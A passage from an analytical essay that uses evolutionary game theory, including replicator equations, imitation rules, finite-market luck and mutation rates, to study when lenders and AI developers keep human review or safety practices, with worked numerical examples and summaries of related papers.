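Review might also become more worthwhile as it spreads. Banks that buy loans may start to insist on it, or professional bodies may write it into their standards. Courts often judge negligence partly by what others in the trade do, so a lender that skips a common precaution is in a weaker position than one that skips a rare one. Leave out the customer premium and let these pressures be worth nx to each reviewer:

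Δ = −0.5 + nx.

With n = 1, Δ is x − 0.5. It is again zero at 50%, but is now −0.1 when 40% of lenders review and +0.1 when 60% do. A market at 45% falls to 10% in about ten units of time, and one at 55% rises to 90% just as fast. Two markets with the same AI, costs and customers can therefore end up with opposite practices because one began with a few more lenders that review.

The payoffs are those of a stag hunt. Lenders earn B − 0.1 each if all of them review and B − 1.0 if none do, but they can get stuck without review because a lender that starts reviewing alone earns only B − 1.5. Traulsen and Hauert call a strategy *risk dominant* if more starting points lead to it than to its rival. At n = 1 neither practice is risk dominant, even though each lender earns 0.9 more when all review than when none do. At n = 2 the threshold falls to 25%, and review becomes risk dominant.

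Insurers are perhaps the most concrete source of such pressure. Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* reports that they now look for audit trails and human-in-the-loop mechanisms when they assess a company's use of AI. OECD's *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* proposes that insurers make cover for AI risks conditional on good risk management. Neither shows that the pressure grows as more companies comply, which the threshold requires. If insurers gave every company that reviews a discount of 0.3 whatever its rivals did, Δ would be −0.2 everywhere and review would still die out. A discount of 0.6 would make review spread from any starting point. It seems plausible that insurers get stricter as review becomes normal, since an insurer that demands review while most of its clients skip it will lose most of them, but this is a guess. A threshold could also come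 from inspectors who can visit only so many firms, or from declining human skill, the subject of *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*.

Where a threshold exists, the outcome depends heavily on the starting point. Loan officers were making lending decisions before AI arrived, so established lenders start close to full review, well above the threshold. An industry that grew up around AI starts near zero because it has no tradition of human decisions. Review should therefore last longer in old professions than in new ones, even at the same error rate.

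A temporary subsidy also has different effects in the two examples. Suppose a one-year subsidy raises the share of reviewers from 40% to 60%. After it ends, the share gradually falls to 50% in the market with the customer premium but keeps rising to 100% in the market with shared expectations.

Ercole (2026), in *The partial adoption trap*, models a similar case with doctors who can use AI, for example to transcribe consultations. Some doctors reorganize their clinics around the tool, some use it only to save themselves time, and some reject it. Reorganizing brings large gains only after enough colleagues have done it too, while using the tool only to save time brings a modest gain whatever colleagues do. The replicator equation then has two stable outcomes, one in which every doctor reorganizes and one in which every doctor uses the tool only to save time.

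In Ercole's model, peer pressure makes more starting points lead to the trap of partial adoption, because doctors face disapproval if they reorganize when their colleagues don't. One of Ercole's remedies is a subsidy for early adopters that shrinks to zero as the gains arrive. In the lending example, when 40% of lenders review, a subsidy above 0.1 per period for each reviewer would make that share rise, and lenders would need less as it rose. Ercole studies the uptake of AI, not the checking of its decisions, and hasn't yet fitted the model to hospital data.

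When customer pressure and shared expectations act together, Δ = (m − 0.5) + (n − m)x. At m = n = 1 the slopes cancel and Δ is +0.5 at every share, so review takes over from any start. This happens because customers support review while it is rare, and shared expectations favor it once it is common. With customer pressure alone, half the organizations would have ended up using review. With shared expectations alone, the outcome would have depended on the starting share.

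### What better AI does to a mix and to a threshold

When only the AI's error rate, e, varies, the stable share of reviewers is 70e − 0.2 with the customer premium, and the threshold is 1.2 − 70e with shared expectations.

| Error rate | Stable share of reviewers (premium, m = 1) | Threshold (expectations, n = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | None; review always spreads |
| 1.5% | 85% | 15% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% |
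| 0.5% | 15% | 85% |
| 0.25% | 0% | None; review always declines |

In the premium market, the share of reviewers falls gradually as the AI improves, so anyone tracking it would see the trend years ahead. In the expectations market, a population of reviewers stays at 100% while the threshold rises towards that level, so surveys of the share would give no warning. When the error rate falls to about 0.29%, the threshold reaches 100% and full review stops being stable.

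The collapse is also hard to undo. Suppose only a few reviewers are left when lenders start giving the AI harder cases and its error rate rises back to 1%. Nearly everyone reviewed at that rate before the collapse, but the share of reviewers is now far below the 50% threshold, so it keeps shrinking. Review recovers by itself only if the error rate rises above 1.71%, the rate at which a lone reviewer makes money without help from shared expectations.

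*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a similar loss of stability in financial markets. In its model, the gain from using AI depends on how many others use it, and participants have different switching costs. The model has a stable state with a mix of methods, a stable monoculture with much higher AI use, and a tipping point between them. As participants care more about their careers, the mixed state and the tipping point move toward each other until both vanish, leaving only the monoculture. The cause of the threshold matters, because there is no coordination failure if the AI systems' signals are independent of one another.

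### Lock-in among AI users

Hila applies several of these ideas to people who use AI, mostly in words rather than mathematics. Besides the prisoner's dilemma between verifying and delegating, the paper describes a coordination game for small groups, such as a start-up or a school project. Group members either disclose their use of AI and record where their material came from, or do neither. Matching the others gives a higher payoff than differing from them, and the payoff is highest when everyone discloses and keeps records. Any payoffs with that ranking give two stable outcomes with a threshold between them.

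Hila then describes three states a society of users might reach. In *delegation lock-in*, people who would rather verify stop doing so because it puts them at a disadvantage once most others delegate. In *stratified assurance*, a lasting minority keeps checking and thinking things through. In *high-integrity provenance*, institutions enforce rules about evidence and sources with rewards and punishments. What users do depends partly on how they influence each other. Hila expects users who merely notice others delegating to do the same, but thinks open discussion of what is acceptable tends to encourage responsible use.

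Delegation lock-in doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma very well. In that game, delegating is advantageous even if nobody else does it, whereas Hila's explanation of lock-in depends on crossing a threshold, with a majority having already switched. If a campaign persuaded most people to verify, their agreement would break down in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could hold if they were past a threshold.

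Stratified assurance resembles a stable mix, but it arises because people want different things. In the lending example, the lenders are identical and payoffs keep the two practices in balance. Hila's minority keeps checking because some of its members value understanding and others won't accept an answer they haven't verified. Firms can differ in a similar way. A mortgage lender that loses 200 from each error would review at an error rate of 1%, while a car-loan company that loses 100 wouldn't. Both practices then survive even if Δ doesn't change with x, at least while the two kinds of lender stay in separate markets.

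Hila also gives an equation for lock-in. The benefit of delegating is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a bonus that grows with the number of people who delegate. Beyond some critical number, quality falls because errors spread and people lose the ability to evaluate what they get. The bonus tends to create a threshold. The fall in quality could create a stable mix, but only if it hurts delegators more than verifiers. If it worsens everyone's information equally, it cancels out of Δ like any other shared harm. The equation doesn't determine which effect is stronger, because Hila gives no matching equation for verifiers.

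The paper's main limit is that it never solves its dynamics. It represents the change from one strategy to the next as an unspecified function of a user's habits, preferences and neighbours. It describes three plausible states but doesn't give the conditions under which each would arise. It also treats users and institutions as separate actors, although a lender is partly both, since it competes like a user but can order its staff to check.

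### When enough members of a group must comply

LaCroix and Mohseni solve their game and find that it can have a threshold and a stable mix at the same time. Their 100 AI researchers work in groups of up to 20, and a researcher who follows the ethical norm gives up a fraction of her resources. If too few members of a group comply, they all risk the shared loss, including those who complied.

A researcher's choice affects this outcome only if her group would otherwise be exactly one member short. Suppose compliance costs 0.1 and a failed group loses 0.5 per member on average, with half the members needed for success (these numbers are invented). A researcher who works alone always decides the outcome, so complying pays and everyone ends up doing it. In groups of five, where three must comply, the advantage of complying is

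Δ = 3x²(1 − x)² − 0.1.

The advantage of complying is greatest at middling levels of compliance and crosses zero at 24% and 76%. Below 24%, groups nearly always fail, so complying is wasted effort and dies out. Above 24%, compliance spreads until it reaches 76%. Beyond that point, most groups succeed anyway, and members do better by leaving the work to others. In groups of twenty, where ten must comply, one member so rarely changes the outcome that compliance dies out from any starting level.

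Compliance can survive even when the harm from ignoring the norm falls equally on everyone in the group. Within any one group, a member who ignores the norm always earns more than one who follows it, by exactly the cost of compliance. But people who comply are slightly more likely to be in groups that succeed, and in small groups this advantage can outweigh the cost. The lenders in the earlier example all shared a single market, so complying gave them no such advantage.

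LaCroix and Mohseni find four patterns across their simulations. Compliance may die out or, only in rare circumstances, take over. The other two patterns have the same pair of stable states, zero compliance and a mix, but differ in where the population spends most of its time. Low costs, small groups, a low required fraction and a greater expected loss from failure (its probability times its size) all help compliance. An unlikely large loss and a likely small one therefore have the same effect on behaviour if the expected loss is the same.

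Smaller groups generally help, as the example with one, five and twenty members shows, but the paper's claim that they help at every level of compliance isn't quite right. Suppose at least half the members must comply, so a group of four needs two and a group of five needs three. If 70% of researchers comply, the chance that one person's choice decides the outcome is 19% in the group of four and 26% in the group of five.

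Based on these results, they advise people who write AI ethics guidelines to keep the burden of compliance low, work through small and voluntary groups, assess the risks accurately, and avoid bundling many demands into one document. They apply this to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 member states were due to consider, and suggest leaving each state room to work out the details. They call such results tentative hypotheses that need empirical support. The model assumes that people who say they will comply actually do, and that people act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one.

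For human review, the harm that group members share would have to be something like a local loss of trust, for example when customers of a small lending network leave all its members after a scandal. Even then, a stable mix may be hard to keep. In some of LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, selection restores a mix of compliers and non-compliers after a small disturbance, yet the population still spends most of its time near zero compliance. The simulated researchers sometimes copy a colleague who is doing worse, or change their behaviour regardless of payoff, and in a population of 100 a run of such accidents can push the group across the threshold.

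## How do imitation, small numbers of competitors and experimentation change the outcome?

The replicator equation excludes chance events like those in LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations. It describes a population so large that luck averages out, and organizations switch practices only because of differences in average payoff. But a town may have just two or three lenders, and each knows what it earned last month without knowing much about why.

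### Copying whoever did better

Suppose a lender sees its own profit for the month and that of one other lender, and remembers nothing earlier. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) asked how someone in this position should choose what to do next, knowing the lowest and highest possible profit but not how likely any profit is. He looked for rules that never lower the user's expected profit, whatever the true odds. Under every such rule, people change what they do only by copying the other person. The best of these rules is never to copy someone who did worse, and to copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in profit.

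Simply copying anyone who did better fails Schlag's test. In the lending model, for example, reviewers earn 0.2 more on average in a large market with an error rate of 2%. But in a month without uncaught errors, a non-reviewer earns 1.2 more than a reviewer, 0.8 from saving on checking and 0.4 from business stealing. It falls behind only when an error gets through and costs it 100. If errors strike lenders independently, the non-reviewer comes out ahead in 98% of monthly comparisons. Lenders that copy whoever did better would therefore abandon review, even though reviewers earn more on average.

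The highest and lowest profits in this market differ by about 101. Under Schlag's rule, a reviewer has a 1.2% chance of copying a non-reviewer whose profit it sees is 1.2 higher, while a non-reviewer that has just lost 100 has about a 98% chance of copying a reviewer. Such losses are rare, but they lead more firms to adopt review than the frequent small differences lead to abandon it, so review spreads.

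If lenders observe one another at random, this rule leads to the replicator equation. The chance of copying is proportional to the gap in that month's profits, so once good and bad months average out, the net flow between the two practices is proportional to Δ. Schlag shows that the equation is a good short-run approximation in a large population. In his main setting, unlike in lending, an action's payoff doesn't depend on what other people choose, but he extends the results to members of two populations who meet at random.

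Schlag's rule is safe but very slow. If each lender makes one comparison a month, review takes about 185 years to spread from 10% of this market to 90%. Keeping longer records would not help much, because monthly results vary so much that a lender would need roughly two thousand years of data on each practice to be reasonably sure of a 0.2 difference. Real lenders make thousands of small decisions and can learn about ordinary mistakes much faster, but they would still learn slowly about rare and expensive ones.

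Several evolutionary models of AI competition use another rule, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, adapted from statistical physics. An organization compares its payoff with that of a random other organization and copies it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_other − π_own))).

Here β is the *selection intensity*, which measures how strongly payoff differences affect copying. At β = 0, the probability of copying is 50% regardless of payoffs. If the other organization's payoff is 0.5 higher, the probability of copying it is 50.1% at β = 0.01, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 10. Organizations can also copy one that is doing worse. At β = 1, the probability of copying one whose payoff is 0.5 lower is 38%.

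In a very large population, this rule gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(βΔ/2),

where tanh is a function that passes through zero and levels off at 1 and −1. When βΔ is small, tanh(βΔ/2) is nearly βΔ/2, which gives the replicator equation running at a different speed. Whatever β is, the share of reviewers moves in the direction of Δ, so the thresholds and stable mixes of the previous section stay where they were.

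That holds only if organizations compare average payoffs, as these models assume. Suppose lenders instead apply the rule to single months, with β = 1 and an error rate of 2%. A reviewer will then copy a non-reviewer it observes about 75% of the time, while a non-reviewer will copy a reviewer only about 25% of the time. The probability of copying barely changes once the payoff gap is large, so a loss of 100 has little more effect than a loss of 5. If real firms learn from recent results, models that use average payoffs overestimate how common review will be wherever its main benefit is preventing rare disasters.

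### Losing less than a rival

The formula for Δ has so far assumed an unlimited number of lenders. With only N of them, it matters that a lender can't compete with itself. If j of the N lenders review, a reviewer meets non-reviewers in (N − j)/(N − 1) of its encounters, and a non-reviewer meets reviewers in j/(N − 1) of its own. Business stealing hurts the reviewer in the first case and helps the non-reviewer in the second. The two fractions add up to N/(N − 1), so

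Δ = deL − c − gN/(N − 1).

At an error rate of 2%, Δ is +0.2 with unlimited lenders, zero with three and −0.2 with two. With the same AI, staff and customers, competition can therefore support review in a crowded market and undermine it in a duopoly. Each lender's profits in the duopoly are as follows.

| | First lender earns | Second lender earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both review | B − 1.4 | B − 1.4 |
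| Only the second reviews | B − 1.6 | B − 1.8 |
| Neither reviews | B − 2.0 | B − 2.0 |

When the first lender drops review, it saves 0.8 and takes 0.4 from its rival, but its extra errors cost 1.4. Its profit falls by 0.2 while its rival's falls by 0.4, so the first lender now looks more successful. If the second lender copies it, each ends up 0.6 worse off than before either dropped review.

Biologists call it spite when an animal harms itself in order to harm another more. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the ESS to finite populations and showed that it involves spite, most of all when the population is small. The lender need not intend to harm its rival. It may have dropped review by mistake, and copying then spreads the change. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*,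 point out that the standard replicator equation can't produce this effect. In a large population, the harm is divided among too many rivals to matter. With a hundred lenders, one that drops review lowers each of the others' payoffs by only about 0.004.

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used the same reasoning against Milton Friedman's idea that firms which survive competition will behave as if they maximized profit. A firm with market power can lower its own chance of survival and still be more likely to survive than its competitors, if it harms them more than itself. This is a problem for the evolutionary defence of markets that goes back to Alchian, because in a small market a practice may spread that no firm would choose on its own account.

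Vega-Redondo (1996) gives a well-known example in which firms choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. Two firms that produce 4 each sell at a price of 4 and earn 16 each, and neither can earn more by changing its own output. If one of them produces 5, the price falls to 3, and it earns 15 while its rival earns 12. That firm earns less than before but more than its rival, so a firm that imitates success will copy it. Vega-Redondo proved that if firms usually imitate success and occasionally experiment, the only long-run outcome is the one in which they take the market price as given and produce the amount that maximizes profit at that price. In this example, each firm ends up producing 6, the price is zero and neither firm earns anything.

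Customers gain from that race because they get more goods at lower prices. The lenders' customers get faster decisions but also more uncaught errors, so whether imitation helps them depends on whether they care more about speed or accuracy. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extends Vega-Redondo's result to several other kinds of competition, including the overuse of shared resources and contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize.

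### When a firm would not follow

A lender that calculates its own profit would not copy the first lender. The second lender earns B − 1.8 if it keeps reviewing and B − 2.0 if it stops, so it does better to keep reviewing, even though it earns less than its rival. The first lender would not have stopped reviewing either if it had done the same calculation. Starting to review changes a lender's own profit by deL − c − g, regardless of how many rivals it has or what they do. A profit-maximizing lender therefore reviews whenever the error rate is above 1.71%.

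Lenders that imitate the most successful lender abandon review at any error rate below 2.29% in a market of two, 2.00% in a market of three, 1.78% in a market of ten and 1.72% in a market of a hundred. So the way firms make decisions matters in a duopoly but hardly at all in a large market. Imitators also can't start a practice that none of them uses. If no lender reviewed and the error rate were 2%, a profit-maximizing lender would start reviewing on its own and gain 0.2. Traulsen and Hauert call best-reply dynamics innovative because the best reply to the current population can be a strategy that nobody in it uses.

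Even an imitator might avoid the trap if it remembered what it used to earn. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, argues that assuming no memory is reasonable for animals that live for one season and leave offspring, but not for firms, which persist from one period to the next and presumably try to learn. In his model, firms copy whatever earned the highest profit in the current or previous period. Under this rule, the lender in the duopoly that has dropped review compares its B − 1.6 with the B − 1.4 that both lenders earned a month earlier. The highest profit either lender remembers came from reviewing, so the lender resumes review and its rival keeps reviewing.

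Memory doesn't restore review in a duopoly that has already given it up, however. If one lender starts reviewing again, its profit rises from B − 2.0 to B − 1.8, but its rival's rises to B − 1.6. Both conclude that not reviewing works better, and the lender stops reviewing even though it had raised its own profit. If both started reviewing in the same month, each would earn B − 1.4 and neither would stop. Memory has a similar effect in Alós-Ferrer's own model, where any output between the level at which each firm maximizes its own profit and Vega-Redondo's competitive level can persist in the long run.

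A single month of memory also gives fairly weak protection. If the first lender goes without review for two consecutive months, both lenders forget the B − 1.4 and the rival copies the first lender. Lenders with longer records could wait out a longer experiment, provided they didn't blame their lower profits on something else, such as a bad year for the economy.

According to Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Vega-Redondo's result also fails if firms' costs differ even slightly, because every outcome in which all firms act alike then recurs some fraction of the time. In their experiments testing this, however, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well. Real lenders differ in their costs, so this matters for human review, but the experiments concerned output, not review.

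Some organizations care about their position relative to rivals for its own sake. Two states competing over military AI might each accept a less reliable system if dropping human checks harms the other side more. The imitating lender also harms itself and harms its rival more, but by accident. A state with this aim would do so deliberately, and neither memory nor careful calculation would stop it. The small-number effect is therefore probably a greater concern for great powers than for two lenders in a small town, who can see what lenders in the next town earn.

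### Luck in a small market

With three lenders and an error rate of 2%, Δ is zero. Payoffs then favour neither practice, so which one the market settles on depends only on chance. Chance has some effect in any finite market, because organizations sometimes copy a rival that is doing worse.

Suppose that non-reviewers have a constant advantage a, equal to −Δ, and let f(i) be the probability that they eventually take over a market of N lenders when there are i of them. If nobody experiments, the market must end with either all lenders reviewing or none, an event called *fixation*. The number of non-reviewers changes by one at a time. Under the copying rule of Traulsen and colleagues, the chance of a step down divided by the chance of a step up is always q = exp(−βa). The probability of a takeover from i must equal its average over the next step, which gives

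f(i + 1) − f(i) = q[f(i) − f(i − 1)].

Each additional non-reviewer therefore raises the probability of a takeover by q times as much as the last one did. Since f(0) = 0, the successive increases are f(1), qf(1), q²f(1) and so on. They must add up to f(N), which is 1, so

f(1) = (1 − q)/(1 − q^N).

If neither practice has an advantage, q is 1, all the increases are equal and f(1) is 1/N.

At an error rate of 1% with ten lenders, the advantage of a non-reviewer is 0.1 + 0.4 × 10/9, or 0.544. With β = 1, q is 0.58, and a lone non-reviewer takes over the market with a probability of 0.42, about four times its chance under pure luck. For a lone reviewer among nine non-reviewers, the advantage changes sign, q becomes 1.72 and the probability of taking over falls to 0.003.

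A practice can also take over by luck, even when its payoff is lower. At an error rate of 2%, ten lenders do slightly better by reviewing (Δ is +0.16), yet a lone non-reviewer still takes over about 4.5% of the time. Molina and Earn (2021) note in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* that this could never happen in an infinite population. The danger mostly disappears in a market of a hundred lenders, because the non-reviewer would have to be lucky many more times in a row.

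### The long run with rare experiments

Suppose that very occasionally a lender switches practice for reasons unrelated to payoff. A market that has settled on full review can then lose it and later regain it. The ratio of the two takeover probabilities, q^(N − 1), determines the share of time the market spends in each condition. With an error rate of 1%, ten lenders and β = 1, the ratio is exp(−4.9), or 0.0074, so the market is without review about 99% of the time. At β = 0.01, it is without review only 51% of the time.

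| Selection intensity β | Time without review, 1% error rate | Time without review, 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 47% |
| 1 | 99% | 20% |

When selection is very weak, the quality of the AI and the cost of review hardly matter. Someone who watched ten such lenders for a long time would see a practice come and go and could easily invent reasons for it.

The effect of β depends on the units of payoff. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between 100 AI developers with β = 1, the same value as in the bottom row of the table. With the prize and development speeds used in its examples, and an even chance of disaster, one unsafe developer among safe ones earns about 76 per round while the others earn about 51. At β = 1, a gap of 25 makes copying practically certain.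 The lenders' gap is only about 0.5, so they still often make mistakes at the same β. Traulsen and colleagues also add up payoffs over all of an organization's encounters instead of averaging them, which strengthens selection in larger populations unless β falls. Estimates of β from experiments with people therefore apply to firms only if the payoffs are on a matching scale.

Modellers often assume that experiments are extremely rare, a shortcut for which Drew Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof gave a general justification in 2006. If each new variant dies out or takes over before the next one appears, the population nearly always consists of one type. A modeller can then ignore mixed populations and treat the process as a series of jumps between uniform ones, each with a probability that depends on how likely a lone newcomer is to take over. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through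 negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses this *small-mutation limit* to calculate how often AI developers behave safely. The limit reduces a problem with many strategies and a hundred developers to a small table of probabilities.

The shortcut requires experiments to be much rarer than they probably are. With ten lenders, an error rate of 1% and β = 1, a successful non-reviewer takes about thirteen months to take over if each lender makes one comparison a month. If each lender experimented once a decade, the market would see a new experiment every year on average, usually before the previous one had spread to every lender or died out. The shortcut therefore works for this market only if each lender experiments far less than once a decade.

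The small-mutation limit is most misleading when the two practices can coexist. In the market where customers pay a premium for review, Δ is 0.5 − x, so half the lenders review. With a hundred lenders and β = 1, the market stays near an even split, but the limit implies that it spends half its time with every lender reviewing and the other half with none. Even with monthly comparisons, chance would take tens of thousands of years to eliminate either practice, and the limit is right only if no lender experiments in that time.

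Traulsen and Hauert note that in a game with a stable mix, the average time until one type takes over grows exponentially with both the population size and the intensity of selection, β. Traulsen and colleagues give the example of a snowdrift game with twenty players, where the stable mix has nine cooperators. Across a wide range of starting points, cooperators eventually take over with a probability of about 15% at β = 0.05 but only about 2% at β = 0.1. Stronger selection holds the population closer to nine cooperators, where they are nearer to dying out than to taking over. The takeover these probabilities describe may lie arbitrarily far in the future.

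When there is a threshold, the market can also take a long time to reach the state where it spends most of its time in the long run. In the previous section, strong shared expectations (n = 2) lowered the threshold for review to 25% at an error rate of 1%. With a hundred lenders and β = 1, the market then spends practically all its time at full review in the small-mutation limit. But if the market starts with no reviewers, only about one experiment in seven thousand leads to review taking over. At ten experiments a year, this would take about seven hundred years on average.

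### Regular experiments

If experiments are common, it is better to include them in the equation. Suppose each organization switches to the other practice at a rate μ for reasons unrelated to payoff. A lender might try out a review team, misread its own policy, or lose the one manager who insisted on checking. Reviewers then leave at a rate μx and new ones arrive at a rate μ(1 − x), so that

dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ + μ(1 − 2x).

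The second term pulls the share of reviewers towards one half. Biologists call μ the mutation rate, and they call the state in which the two terms cancel a mutation–selection balance.

At an error rate of 1% in a large market, Δ is −0.5, and review dies out without experimentation. With experimentation at μ = 0.01, the share of organizations that review settles at about 2%, roughly μ divided by the disadvantage of reviewing (0.01/0.5).

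The two lenders that still review protect few customers, but review can spread from them if conditions change. Suppose the lenders start giving the AI harder cases and its error rate rises to 2%, which makes Δ +0.2. Starting from the 2% of lenders that still review, and with experiments continuing at the same rate, review spreads to half the market in about fourteen units of time. If no lenders reviewed and none experimented, copying could never restart review, however profitable it had become.

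If copying drives the decline, though, the lenders that make up the surviving 2% keep changing. A lender that starts reviewing stops after about two units of time on average, and another takes its place. Few of them would have experienced staff or well-tested procedures when the market needed them.

The equation also assumes that lenders start reviewing by accident as easily as they stop. But a lender can stop through neglect, for example by not replacing a loan officer who leaves, whereas starting requires hiring and training people. If accidents only removed review, the 2% would vanish because nothing would replenish it. Accidental loss at a rate above 0.2 could eliminate review even in the market where Δ is +0.2. The survival of a remnant therefore depends on how many non-reviewers try reviewing, not on how often lenders change practice overall.

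### Experiments and thresholds

Experiments can do more when the starting point decides the outcome. With shared expectations at an error rate of 1%, Δ is x − 0.5, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = (x − 0.5)[x(1 − x) − 2μ].

The share of reviewers stops changing at one half and wherever x(1 − x) equals 2μ, which happens at

x = (1 ± √(1 − 8μ))/2.

With μ = 0.01, the two stable outcomes are at about 2% and 98%, close to the original model's outcomes of none and all. With μ = 0.1, they are at 28% and 72%. At μ = 1/8 they meet at one half, and above that rate the market ends at one half from any starting point, because so many lenders switch at random that expectations no longer keep most of them on the same practice.

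An experimentation rate of 1/8 is high, but much lower rates are enough when the threshold lies near one end. At an error rate of 0.5%, shared expectations sustain full review only while more than 85% of lenders take part. The outcome with high review then disappears once μ exceeds about 0.006. At μ = 0.01, a market that starts with every lender reviewing drifts down to 85% over about thirty units of time, then falls to 10% in less than twenty more. A survey could detect the slow decline before the collapse, which it couldn't do under pure copying.

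Experimentation can also help review spread. At an error rate of 1.5%, the threshold is 15%, and a market without review stays that way if lenders only copy each other. If μ exceeds about 0.006, enough lenders try reviewing to push the market over the threshold, and about 99% of lenders end up reviewing. Experimentation therefore tends to establish review when it is nearly worthwhile on its own, and to eliminate it when it persists only because other lenders review.

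A regulator that wants to encourage experiments would need to know which of these markets it faces. At an error rate of 1.5%, a programme that helps lenders try out review costs little and may permanently change the market. At 0.5%, letting a few lenders skip review as an experiment could be enough to end a practice that all the others follow.

### AI that stops exploring

How much organizations experiment may depend on AI. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a 2026 article in the journal *Strategy Science*, models an industry in which every firm lets its own AI agent choose its business model. Each agent has a catalogue of perhaps billions of possible business models and a set of theories about the results each would produce. It picks the business model with the best predicted results over a limited number of periods. It then observes the results of that choice, but not what the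 alternatives would have produced, and updates its confidence in each theory by Bayes' rule.

The agents explore at first and can find business models that nobody has used before. Eventually the industry approaches a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each firm's choice is best according to its agent's predictions. Those predictions are almost exactly right about everything the agent observes, but they may be quite wrong about business models it never tries. New business models become rare long before the agents have tried everything in their catalogues, and firms can remain stuck with an inferior model. This holds even if the market produces consequences that don't fit the agents' existing categories, so that they have to add new ones.

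The model doesn't include human review, but the mechanism could affect it. Suppose a team of loan officers would catch 70% of a lender's errors, enough to make review worthwhile, but the lender's AI agent predicts they would catch only 40%. At an error rate of 2%, the agent expects review to save 0.8, which just covers the cost of the team and doesn't make up for the business lost to faster rivals, so it recommends against review. Its forecast of losses from unreviewed decisions turns out to be accurate, which makes it more confident in its predictions generally, even though the 40% estimate is never tested.

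If every lender stopped trying alternatives, μ would fall towards zero. At an error rate of 1%, cutting μ from 0.01 to 0.0001 would reduce the share of lenders that still review from one in fifty to one in five thousand. But the same lack of experimentation could protect review in a market that already had it. At an error rate of 0.5%, full review held in place by shared expectations can survive if nobody tests the alternative, but not if lenders experiment regularly. Lock-in preserves whatever practice the agents settle on, and nothing in the model makes that practice more or less likely to involve people.

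The article relies on people to break the lock-in. A manager can restart exploration by adding a new business model to the agent's catalogue or a new kind of consequence for it to record. In the lending case, a manager could have a few branches try review. The article assumes that people, unlike current AI systems, can notice what their own way of seeing a problem leaves out. It supports this assumption with research on the differences between human and machine cognition, but leaves open whether the advantage will last.

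Managers who can intervene don't always have a reason to. The more an industry earns under its current strategies, the more a firm risks by disturbing them, and above some level of profit the managers in the model rationally leave them alone. A lender in that position wouldn't try review, even if review would have made it more money, because its only evidence is years of satisfactory results without it.

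## Which penalties, audits and customer checks let oversight persist?

A lender whose managers see no reason to try review may still start if a regulator, an auditor or its customers make skipping it expensive. Most evolutionary models of such pressure are about companies that develop AI. Many of them build on the race model introduced in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019).

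### A race for one large prize

Two developers race to dominate a field with AI. A safe developer needs W rounds of work, while an unsafe one skips safety and ethics procedures, works s times as fast and so needs only W/s rounds. In each round the two share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds, and a safe developer pays a cost c for its precautions. The first to finish takes a prize B, which they split if they finish together.

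Unsafe developers may be found out in any round, in which case they earn nothing for that round. They may also suffer a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned. The probability of this disaster is p for a developer that never takes precautions and p/2 for one that skips them half the time.

Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Developers imitate one another under the copying rule of Traulsen and colleagues and very rarely experiment. The main examples have 100 developers, with s = 1.5, b = 4, c = 1 and B = 10,000.

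In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market benefit only 4, so b and c hardly matter. Two safe developers earn about 50 each per round, which is the unit for the payoffs that follow. A safe developer with an unsafe rival loses the race and earns roughly 0. Two unsafe developers split the prize but finish s times as fast, so each expects s(1 − p) per round. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize and expects twice that, 2s(1 − p).

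Developers as a group therefore earn more by being safe if 1 exceeds s(1 − p), which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

Selection favours safety only if safe conduct is risk dominant, that is, if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. This requires 1 + 0 to exceed 3s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the two conditions divide the range of disaster risks as follows.

| Disaster risk | Developers together earn more if | Selection favours |
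|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | All are unsafe | Unsafe conduct |
| 33% to 78% | All are safe | Unsafe conduct |
| Above 78% | All are safe | Safe conduct |

Han and colleagues call the middle range of risk the dilemma zone and argue that a short race needs regulation only there. At a risk of 60%, for example, an unsafe developer earns 1.2 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while a safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one. Conditional safety doesn't help, because the rival is already ahead by the time a developer retaliates. More competitors extend the dilemma zone, up to a risk of 94% with five teams, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe team, and that team wins.

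Safety is less secure at risks above 78% than the table suggests. At a risk of 90%, a lone safe developer among unsafe ones still earns nothing, while the others expect 0.15 each. The payoffs form a stag hunt with a threshold at about 18% safe developers. Safe conduct does well in the race model only because, over a very long time, random changes move the population up across that threshold more often than down.

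In a race of a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so speed matters little and the chance of being found out matters a great deal. If disaster is impossible but an unsafe developer is found out in half of all rounds, selection favours safe development, even though each developer would earn 1.5 per round if all were unsafe and only 1 if all were safe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators in a long race may need to encourage risk-taking.

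They find a similar mismatch when nobody ever finds out, for disaster risks between 25% and 50%, but this result depends on a questionable entry in the payoff table. A conditionally safe developer with an unsafe rival is also unsafe from the second round on, yet the table assigns it no disaster risk. If it faced the same risk as its rival, this second mismatch would disappear.

### From racing developers to reviewing lenders

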